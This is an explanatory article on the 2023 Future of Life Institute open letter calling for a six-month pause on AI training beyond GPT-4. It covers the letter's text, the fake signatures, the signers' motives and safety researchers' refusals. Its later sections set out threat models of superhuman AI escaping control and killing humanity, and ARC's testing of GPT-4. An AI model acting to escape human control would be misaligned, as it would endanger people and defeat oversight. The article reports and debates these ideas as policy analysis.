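# How the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments was received

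## What the letter asked for and how it was released

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on dangerous technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter*, which asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was the newest model from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the leading frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest level of capability of its day. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the businessman Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No laboratory paused, and a year later FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

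### The moment and the drafters

The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, and OpenAI's rivals were hurrying to respond. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper on the letter's early signers, gives examples of the haste. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when the company put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. At Google, managers declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review to release AI products sooner.

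Governments were moving more slowly. On 29 March, as the letter was making headlines, the British government published a paper promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation", according to GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The European Union was still negotiating its AI rules, and the United States had only a voluntary framework for assessing risk.

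FLI was founded in 2014. Its early backers included Musk and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Its president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Much of its work concerns existential risk, which for AI means the risk of human extinction or of humans permanently losing control over the future. Musk's involvement in the campaign drew suspicion from the start because he had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and since become a critic of the company. The Musk Foundation was also a major donor to FLI. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Tegmark denied the letter aimed to hold back a competitor and said Musk had no role in drafting it.

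The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which it published on 31 March, that its staff wrote the letter. They consulted Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and other AI experts, along with the heads of several AI non-profits. Everyone else learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign it, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer agreed with any particular sentence. People's reasons for signing varied widely.

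### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) fills less than two pages before the list of names. It opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote supports this with twelve varied works, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, about machines that far surpass human intelligence. A second footnote cites interviews in which the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, acknowledged risks or urged caution. The drafters then quote the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement signed by thousands of scientists, on the need to plan for advanced AI with care. They write that no such planning is happening and that the laboratories are in an "out-of-control race"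 to build systems that not even their makers can "understand, predict, or reliably control".

The drafters then asked four rhetorical questions. The first two were whether people should let machines flood the news and the internet with propaganda and falsehoods, and whether to hand every job over to machines, even the fulfilling ones. The other two were whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Propaganda and job losses were already current issues in 2023, while the last two questions concern existential risk. The drafters did not rank these dangers or put a probability on any of them, so people with quite different worries could find their own on the list.

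Such decisions, the drafters wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They proposed that developers build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The greater a system's potential effects, they added, the stronger that confidence has to be.

The letter quoted OpenAI to show that the industry had partly conceded the point. In a recent statement on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any task), OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." The reply is effective rhetoric, but the quotation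 supports a milder request than the one FLI went on to make, because OpenAI had left the timing open and had mentioned outside review and slower growth rather than a halt.

The letter called for an immediate pause of "at least 6 months" in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. FLI wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day the news broke that the letter did not define a model's "power" or explain how anyone would verify that training had stopped.

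During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing and overseeing them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal law, where it is the highest standard of proof. A footnote cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Those principles require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a looser test. A regulator can know about a risk and still judge it reasonable because it is small or the benefits outweigh it, whereas the letter's standard would rule out almost any danger that someone seriously suspects.

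The letter ends with a list of governance measures and the promise of a "long AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had. The drafters wrote that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. These are precedents for restraint, but human cloning and eugenics are poor precedents for a six-month pause because the restraint on them has been meant to last.

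Developers could have gone on improving existing systems during the pause, and the drafters urged them to make those systems more accurate, easier to interpret and better "aligned", meaning that they do what people intend. FLI did not ask for a stop to AI research in general, nor did it ask OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4 or any company to take a product off the market. Most AI companies and university researchers could have carried on as before, and FLI's FAQ described those affected as "a very small pool of actors".

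### What FLI added in the following weeks

In the FAQ, Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff explained what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. They wrote that most researchers accept training compute as a good proxy for a model's power. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A pause could therefore apply to every training run above some compute threshold, though FLI did not suggest a number.

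On 12 April 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause*, a longer paper for governments, which explains why compute is a convenient target for regulation. Training a model like GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips running for months. Officials can measure computing power more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and only a few firms supply the chips. The paper also reproduces an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next closest model, Google's Minerva, and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If that is roughly right, a limit set at GPT-4's level would have restricted OpenAI immediately but let the developers of the other models on the paper's chart increase their compute at least eightfold. Such a limit would have been hard to apply, however, because OpenAI had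 not published the true figure.

Most of the paper turns the letter's brief list of governance measures into specific proposals.

| Measure in the letter | Proposal in *Policymaking in the Pause* |
|---|---|
| New regulatory authorities for AI | National AI agencies with powers to demand impact assessments and enforce the results, on a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek |
| Oversight of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | Access to large amounts of compute only after a risk assessment; identity checks on customers of chip suppliers and cloud providers; chip firmware that alerts regulators to unauthorised training runs |
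| Watermarking and provenance, to identify synthetic content and trace leaked models | Compulsory watermarks in AI models; standards for labelling AI-generated content; laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human |
| Auditing and certification | Compulsory certification by accredited outside auditors before high-risk systems reach the market |
| Liability for harm | Strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for developers of general-purpose systems |
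| Public money for technical safety research | At least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No separate proposal |

Hardly any of these recommendations depend on a pause, and FLI offered them "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". It admitted that governments might not carry out all of them in six months, but said the pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started.

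FLI was not consistent about how long the pause should last. The letter asked for at least six months, while the FAQ describes a pause "for 6 months". According to the policy paper, FLI had asked the laboratories to pause until they had protocols ensuring that their systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which could take years. People who argued over the pause were therefore not always judging the same proposal. When asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up, FLI answered that six months was too short for that. This answer works for a fixed term, but it doesn't address a pause that lasts until the safety problem is solved.

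FLI's historical model was the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA, held at the Californian conference centre that gave the 2017 AI principles their name. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that they might create a hazard by accident, and scientists halted certain experiments. At the conference, researchers and government experts ruled out some experiments and agreed safety rules for the rest. By FLI's account, biotechnology then made huge progress. The case shows that a research community can stop, write rules and start again. But the biologists were restraining their own work, whereas the people behind the pause letter were mostly asking others, a handful of competing companies, to stop.

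### The broken embargo and the false names

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) privately gathered hundreds of signatures before publishing the letter. Struckman and Kupiec say this happened "weeks" ahead of publication, though the letter names GPT-4 and so can hardly have circulated for more than about two. FLI's *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* treats 22 March as the release date, but the public saw the letter about a week later. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* says it was published on a Tuesday, which would be 28 March, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Bengio's own institute, Mila, says he signed on 29 March.

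FLI planned to release the letter under embargo, meaning that journalists would see the text early and agree to hold their stories until a set time. Somebody shared it on social media before FLI was ready to check who was signing. Pranksters found the form, and the names that appeared included Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly denied having signed. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, reported that Bill Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were near the top of the list even before the embargo lifted, so Altman seemed to be calling for a halt to his own company's work. Aguirre told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's was added.

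FLI kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff had caught up with the checking. It told Vice that it had confirmed the notable signatories by contacting them directly. But the list had already lost some credibility, and several people working in AI told Gorrell that they did not trust any of it. There was soon better evidence for the best-known names. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Bengio defended the pause at a press conference on the Wednesday.

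### How many people signed

Published signature counts differ by tens of thousands and do not rise steadily over time. Kahn counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. Also on 31 March, Akhil (2023) put the number at over 30,000 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, FLI's monthly newsletter. The April policy paper gives "over 20,000", and a PDF of the letter that FLI generated on 5 May gives 27,565. Struckman and Kupiec, writing at about that time, give more than 50,000. In 2026 the counter on FLI's page for the letter stood at 31,810.

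The most likely explanation is that some of these figures count submissions and others count names that FLI had checked. Journalists in the first week could see only the displayed list, while FLI knew how many people had filled in the form. If the checked total rose as staff worked through the backlog, that would explain the April and May figures and the slow rise to 31,810 afterwards. The 50,000 would then be a count of all submissions, including duplicates and jokes. This is an inference, because Struckman and Kupiec give no source for their number and FLI has not published an explanation of the differences. FLI has given a figure of 30,000 or a little more in all its later statements, and that is the safer figure to use.

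## Why people signed

The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 PDF of the letter listed about 110 signatories as the most prominent. Roughly three in five were academics. Many worked on machine learning or related areas of computer science, but the list also included professors of physics and molecular evolution, a retired American diplomat and a children's author. They differed widely about what AI was likely to do and how soon, but most of those who explained why they signed believed that a few companies were moving too fast for the rest of society to keep up.

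### The main groups

Yoshua Bengio was the best-known machine-learning academic to sign. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers, himself included, had expected systems as good as GPT-4 to take another ten or twenty years, and human-level AI perhaps fifty. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. When he signed, he mainly feared what people would do with the technology, such as running disinformation campaigns or concentrating power in a few companies or countries. He thought it was technically wrong to suggest that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from much of what "longtermists", who give great weight to the far future, had written about existential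 risk. In the later radio interview, he put more stress on losing control of future systems.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, told the World Economic Forum that regulators needed a pause to catch up because the technology was moving very fast and governments very slowly. He was not too concerned about GPT-4 "going rogue" and thought misuse much more likely in the short run. Someone could, for example, have a model read people's social media posts and write propaganda tailored to each of "a million people before lunch". But he considered it irresponsible to build AI more capable than humans without first working out how to control it, and compared this to generating nuclear power with uncontained explosions.

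Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, told Murray, who was writing for the university, that he wanted a moratorium mainly because of the potential for unforeseen dangers. Padhraic Smyth, a fellow computer scientist there, said that researchers were far from fully understanding the models' limitations and dangers.

Safety researchers signed because of existential risk. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI and a research scientist at DeepMind, signed, as did her DeepMind colleagues Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. All three were asking their own employer to pause. FLI's list of prominent signatories has nobody from OpenAI or from Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Connor Leahy, who ran the small safety-focused AI company Conjecture, did not agree with everything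 in the text but thought it a good reality check. Mowshowitz also reports that Nate Soares, who ran the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter asked too little but signed because it was a step in the right direction.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who testified about AI in the US Senate that May, was a prominent critic of large language models. He found them unimpressive but still wanted to halt them. A system can do damage without being brilliant if it is unreliable and companies build it into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, took this view of the whole industry, telling Struckman and Kupiec that "all of this is just bad engineering" and asking them to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things.

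The policy figures who signed included Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that Ó hÉigeartaigh explained on BBC radio why he had signed.

The motives of the business people who signed drew the most suspicion. Elon Musk had quarrelled with OpenAI, and Emad Mostaque's Stability AI competed with it. A limit at GPT-4's level would probably have done Stability little harm in the short run, because OpenAI was well ahead. Jaan Tallinn's interests are less clear. The FLI co-founder, who had made his name with Skype, had invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic and was an observer on Anthropic's board. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said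 he had invested in such companies to gain influence over them, not to make a profit. He also estimated that each new generation of models carried a 1 to 50% risk of destroying all life on the planet, which would be reason enough to ask for a pause without a commercial motive.

### What early signers told two MIT students

The fullest evidence about motives comes from Struckman and Kupiec, who were studying computer science at MIT. In the spring of 2023 they wrote to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and interviewed 21 signatories in person or by call. People without time for an interview could fill in one of two online questionnaires. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

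About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part. Most of them had been among the first to sign, and people at MIT were probably over-represented. One interviewee, the former Microsoft executive Yu-Ting Kuo, had not signed. Struckman and Kupiec point out that the study leaves out people who shared the letter's caution but rejected its solution. They tend to report findings in phrases such as "almost none" and "a large majority" instead of counts. The study is therefore good evidence of the range of reasons that early, expert signers had, but weak evidence of how common each reason was. It provides very little evidence about the tens of thousands who signed later through FLI's website.

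The main finding is that almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a moratorium was necessary and, separately, that one would happen. Many interviewees wanted a pause they did not expect to get. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought it would be "a particularly wise decision" to give everybody a chance to breathe. Another signer could not think of any technology in history whose adoption would have gone worse with a six-month cooling-off period.

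Other signers did not want the pause the letter requested. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but he saw that the names at the top of the list would attract public attention. One anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive who ran a research firm, said he had neither expected nor hoped for a pause, and he doubted that any signer expected one. He told the students that he did not want OpenAI or any other company "to stop doing what it's doing". He wanted regulators to be able to inspect the data and methods behind new models, and he considered the letter the only way to get that much attention.

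Perilli was wrong about at least one of the other signers. In April, Tallinn still gave a double-digit percentage chance that the letter would somehow bring about a real pause.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". He told the students that doomsday was not imminent and that people had to deal with "the clear and present danger", which for him included political polarisation, the loss of white-collar jobs and a wave of better phishing emails. He signed because he saw the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders, some of them from industry, said AI was too important to leave to the free market. That is a fair reading of the part where FLI wrote that unelected tech leaders must not make these decisions, but it leaves out most of the letter.

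Most of the interviewees shared Vardi's priorities. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. They worried about convincing falsehoods, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, and the low pay and poor treatment of the workers who label training data. Most also mentioned jobs. James Koppel, a software researcher, was one of the few whose main concern was existential risk. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Like most of the group, Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, signed because he agreed with the letter on balance. He did not agree with everything in it, but its sentiment was "aligned with what I believe".

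### Whom they hoped to reach

If the signers did not expect a pause, they must have had another reason to sign. Struckman and Kupiec found that they had three audiences in mind.

Several signers were technologists who sympathised with the people building the models and blamed competition for the haste. They thought some developers would like to be more careful but could not justify it while their rivals pressed on, and that a public letter from respected colleagues would give them an excuse to slow down. Reiner said it gave "some cover to companies for being cautious", and he believed that the companies had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know what they would have done otherwise. Perilli thought this was naive, because people who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way. Perilli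 seems to have judged the companies better, since FLI's own director later concluded that they had sped up.

Many signers put more faith in regulators. Winfield said regulators would make a difference, unlike a thousand signatures. But John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, doubted that governments understood technology as anything except a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola of MIT was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving, though he expected it to "mess it up". Russell later told Henshall of TIME that the letter and similar warnings had "made governments receptive" to the need for action on safety.

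Nearly everyone mentioned the public as an audience for the letter. Interviewees complained that people heard about AI either as a machine that would kill them or as a toy that did their homework. Joe Kwon, who worked on making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. Bengio also thought it was worth starting a discussion that included all of society, though he saw only a slim chance of persuading the companies.

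### The argument for coordinating early

Another, more ambitious argument for the pause was that AI companies would one day need to stop, perhaps at short notice, and that a small pause in 2023 would make that later pause possible.

In this argument, each company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than race, but none wants to slow down alone and lose ground to the rest. Each company's decision therefore depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to keep to it. Zvi made the same point more generally, writing that people often fail to coordinate mainly because they do not believe that anyone else will. If the companies paused once and nobody cheated, each would have some grounds for trusting the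 others next time, and they would know whom to call and how to check that the others were complying.

Zvi supported the pause "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and for the precedent it would set, so in his view it hardly mattered that six months was too short to solve anything. The companies would agree to stop, use the time to work out some common safety rules, and build on that to get better regulation. He thought the pause would have very little direct effect on progress, since the companies could still collect data, refine their existing models and build products. He also doubted that the next model would be dangerous enough to threaten human survival.

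Zvi argued that a pause should start before the danger is clear, because people who wait until it is no longer too early will find that it is already too late. He compared the pause with a test that the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, had run on GPT-4 to see whether it could pose a threat to humanity. The test was close to useless as a safeguard, because the testers had a weaker version than the one OpenAI released, and within two weeks of the release OpenAI gave the model plug-ins that extended what it could do. Zvi still thought the test well worth doing as a rehearsal for a time when such tests might matter. He also argued that training was the right thing to practise stopping, because it is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas almost anyone can build on a model that already exists.

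Nell Watson, one of the first to sign, wrote in *Statement on the Open Letter on AI* that countries had managed to agree on nuclear testing, acid rain and the ozone layer, so perhaps they could agree on AI. But those agreements were between governments, and the Future of Life Institute was asking competing companies to act first, and within weeks.

The coordination argument has two weak points. First, it works best if mistrust is the main thing keeping companies from pausing. If a company gains by racing whatever its rivals do, it would learn nothing useful from a successful pause, and only an outside authority could hold it to the next one. Bengio's remarks suggest that he saw this as at least part of the problem. He suspected that many people inside the companies wanted regulation because less cautious firms had enjoyed a competitive advantage since ChatGPT. Second, the letter asked for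 little. Zvi defended the pause partly on the ground that companies would give up almost nothing, but their agreement to such a pause would be poor evidence that they would agree to give up a model worth billions.

Tallinn explained on the podcast that FLI's team had held a call about the state of AI on 21 March, about a week before the letter was published, and had written it in a hurry. The six-month figure was added to some drafts and removed from others. It stayed in because a short pause would give people confidence that a pause was possible at all, and because even a refusal, which Tallinn had considered, would be informative. If FLI had asked for an indefinite pause, the companies could have said that they would gladly have stopped for six months, so asking for six months removed that excuse.

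Tallinn also wanted the companies to commit to a time. Their leaders often spoke, in public and in private, about the need to be careful and to coordinate, but never said when they would do so. He described the letter as a way of asking "how about now?"

His other aim was to create what game theorists call common knowledge. Many people, including some who worked in the laboratories, were worried about the race, but none could be sure how many others felt the same. A public list of names would show them who else was worried, and each would know that the others could see it too. FLI's Max Tegmark similarly said in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that people had been anxious but had kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". This is a better reason for signing than the hope of setting a precedent, which required the companies to pause. Few signers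 expected that, but the list could show how many people were worried even if every company ignored it.

### Signing without agreeing

Is it defensible to sign a request that you expect to fail, or that you only partly support?

People can sign a letter in good faith without expecting it to succeed, since they regularly ask for things they think are right but unlikely. Yoshua Bengio compared the letter to campaigns against climate change, which have often fallen short without making the campaigners wrong to try. At the Future of Life Institute's press conference, he said that six months would not be enough but that "we have to start somewhere", as Mila reported. Robert O'Callahan, who worked for Google, wrote in *Why I Signed The "Pause" Letter* (2023) that he agreed with what the letter said. He added that his reasons did not include admiration for Elon Musk, a belief that the pause would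 solve everything or confidence that it would happen.

Signing a text you disagree with is harder to justify, but people who defend doing so can point out that no document with thousands of signatures will satisfy everyone who signs it. If everyone held out for their own wording, there would be no joint letters, only separate statements that few people would read. Zvi wrote that critics who wanted every later step settled before they would support the first one "can't coordinate, and won't". He was glad that the letter existed, though he had serious complaints about it. He thought FLI had conflated two kinds of danger, such as job losses and human extinction, that call for very different responses. He also thought that requiring confidence in a system's positive effects came close to a ban on new systems, and that anyone who wanted a ban should say so.

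Readers cannot see these reservations, so when they see a famous computer scientist's name under a paragraph about nonhuman minds that might replace us, they naturally assume the scientist takes the idea seriously. Struckman and Kupiec observe that the letter became famous because expert signatures made it credible. Some of that credibility came from people who rejected the claims it supported. This also weakens Tallinn's case, because the list could show that many experts were worried, but not that they shared the same worry or wanted the same remedy. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson noted that many of the signers were his friends and colleagues, and that they probably agreed about little else. He asked that any shutdown at least have a coherent reason behind it. Legislators acting on the letter would have needed one too, because a rule against phishing would be very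 different from a rule against training GPT-5.

Perhaps the fairest way to judge the signers is to ask whether they would have been content if the companies had agreed to pause. Bengio, Reiner and O'Callahan clearly would have been. Vardi was more supportive than his remark about "almost every line" suggests. He also raised the possibility of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, and he objected to FLI's reasons more than to the idea of restraint. Perilli would not have been content, since he did not want OpenAI to stop, and neither would Baeza-Yates, who thought the request itself was wrong. Both used the letter to get attention for something else, which a reader probably could not have known.

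FLI could have avoided some of this by asking for less. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support tools that would let the world "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and one policy expert who had talked to many of the signers told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Those signers could sincerely support what they signed. But such a statement leaves open when the companies would be willing to stop, which is the question Tallinn most wanted them to answer.

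## Why some safety researchers refused to sign

Some of the people most worried about existential risk from advanced AI did not sign the pause letter, although the same worry had led Tallinn, Krakovna and Soares to sign. Many of those who refused had thought about the risk for years. Some of them believed FLI had asked for much too little. Others believed that pausing large training runs would do no good, or that FLI had argued for a pause too loosely for them to sign.

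### Yudkowsky's case for shutting everything down

The best-known refusal came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who had spent two decades warning about superhuman AI. He wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that he had not signed because he thought the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He respected the people who had signed, and he thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none.

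FLI had warned about AI with "human-competitive" intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the threshold that mattered came later, when AI became smarter than people. He argued that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen then, and that a laboratory might cross a critical line without noticing. He expected that building such a system, under anything like the conditions of 2023, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. A very capable system could kill people without hating them, in his view, if it pursued some other goal and had no concern for human life, because it would have uses for the matter they are made of. He wrote that engineers might in principle build a system that did care, but that they did not yet know how. He thought humans would have no chance in a conflict with an AI smarter than they were, and compared it to the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first.

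Yudkowsky noted that more than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023. Making superhuman AI safe, merely in the sense that it does not kill everybody, "could very reasonably take at least half that long", he wrote. On that estimate, a six-month pause would provide a sixtieth of the roughly thirty years needed. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive this one, so the method would have to work on the first serious attempt. He saw no sign that the companies were preparing for that. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do the alignment research, and DeepMind, he wrote, had no plan at all.

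The thirty-year figure is only an analogy, since the time it took to invent a technology is a poor guide to how long it will take to make it safe. But the case against a six-month pause does not depend on that figure. Anyone who thinks the problem needs even five years has to explain what a six-month pause would lead to. Tallinn and Zvi answered that a short pause would make a longer one easier to arrange. Yudkowsky wrote that he would back a plan for survival that needed only a six-month moratorium to get started, but that no such plan existed.

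Yudkowsky's argument depends more on his near-certainty of disaster than on his timetable. Zvi, who shared most of his concerns but not his confidence, wrote that for somebody with Yudkowsky's beliefs this was the only known sane proposal. Scott Aaronson, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, also thought his conclusions followed from his premises. A person who puts the risk of extinction at 5% may still want to slow AI down, but has less reason to accept the sacrifices Yudkowsky would.

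### The treaty and the airstrikes

Yudkowsky wanted governments to stop all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for their own armed forces. Governments would shut down the big clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for a training run, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms reduced the amount developers needed. He would have liked to exempt systems that worked only on biology problems and never learned from internet text, but he would drop the exemption if it complicated matters at all.

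A ban on large training runs fails if a single country stays outside it and builds the dangerous system. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs.

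Many readers took Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on rogue data centres as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. In a note on 31 March, he explained that he meant conventional strikes, and that the nuclear risk lay in how the other country might retaliate. He asked readers to imagine that Britain, the United States and China believed a large GPU cluster could kill everyone, and that Russia was about to build one. The three countries would want to destroy it even if Russia threatened nuclear retaliation. If Russia thought they were bluffing, it might go ahead and cause a war that neither side wanted. He argued that the three would therefore be safer if they announced exactly what they would do, well in advance. He cited Israel's 1981 air raid on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent.

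Osirak is a precedent for the easier case, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Against a nuclear power, the policy works only if the other government believes the threat. Announcing the threat in advance makes a misunderstanding less likely, but also makes it harder for the allies to back down if they are wrong about the cluster. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance ready to strike outsiders would be extraordinary. He did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and thought everyone would die, but he wanted to set out what it would take to avoid that.

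Much of the online argument that followed was about whether Yudkowsky had called for violence. He answered on 30 March that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force. He wrote that he had been open about this so that people could argue that the treaty was not worth it. Zvi defended him, arguing that governments enforcing an agreement are very different from private citizens attacking a laboratory, and was confident that Yudkowsky would condemn such an attack. But Zvi would have left out the two sentences that critics quoted most.

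Some of the criticism came from people close to the safety movement. Readers discussed the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. One was alarmed that a prominent member of the community wanted governments to commit to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. This reader saw the proposal as "naive utilitarianism", in which people talk themselves into drastic acts because the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

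A reporter also asked about the article at a White House press briefing. Both Zvi and a reader on the forum compared the exchange to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which politicians dismiss warnings about an approaching comet. The public may have been more receptive. Zvi cited a recent poll in which 46% of Americans, and 60% of adults under thirty, were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. People can have that fear without wanting an indefinite ban, let alone airstrikes, but the poll suggests that Yudkowsky's basic worry was more widely shared than the reaction to his article implied.

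### Why Soares signed and Yudkowsky did not

Soares signed the letter, but according to Zvi he endorsed the TIME article more fully. Both Soares and Yudkowsky considered a six-month pause "an improvement on the margin".

Soares and Yudkowsky both thought the request was good but inadequate, and they responded differently. Soares signed and said separately that the world needed much more. Yudkowsky did not sign because he worried about what such a modest request would teach people. Friends had told him that outsiders, on first learning about the risk of extinction, often replied that perhaps nobody should build such a system. He thought this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and he did not want to tell these people that six months would fix the problem.

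Eliezer Yudkowsky's refusal to sign may even have helped the signers. Stein-Perlman (2023) had posted the letter's text on the Effective Altruism Forum as *FLI open letter*, and people there were discussing the suspicion that it was a ploy by developers who had fallen behind OpenAI. Greg Colbourn, who favoured a global moratorium, thought Yudkowsky's TIME article was a good answer to that suspicion. It is hard to see a commercial motive in a demand to close the whole industry.

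### Whether a cap on training would slow AI down

Other safety researchers refused because they expected a pause to have the wrong effect. They made many of their arguments on LessWrong, a forum whose members had debated the dangers of AI for years. Several of the sharpest comments came from people who said they would welcome more time.

One researcher did not sign because he thought a pause could speed up the research most likely to lead to general AI. He expected very dangerous AI to arrive eventually and wanted it to arrive later, because he thought the world was badly unprepared but making slow, steady progress in getting ready. He believed, without being very confident, that the path to general AI mostly ran through research into new methods, and that scaling up known methods would become the main route only in the future. If so, companies that could not train larger models would put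 more effort into getting better results from the computing power they were allowed, and would find the new methods sooner. He saw some value in the letter as practice for a later pause, but not enough to outweigh this. He did not blame people who signed.

The best reply is that the effect would have been small over six months. Zvi thought that OpenAI could train GPT-5 six months later and end up with a model almost six months better. On that view, a pause would not slow research or speed it up much. There was also no obvious alternative to limiting training, since a ban on new ideas would be nearly impossible to police.

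Yudkowsky's plan instead had governments keep lowering the ceiling on computing power as research made each unit go further. This could work for a while, but every reduction brings more developers under the rules and makes enforcement harder. Companies moving people and chips from large training runs to research is therefore a more serious problem for a long cap than for the six months FLI requested. How serious depends on how easily they can make that move and how much they can learn from smaller models. Nobody in the discussion had good figures for either.

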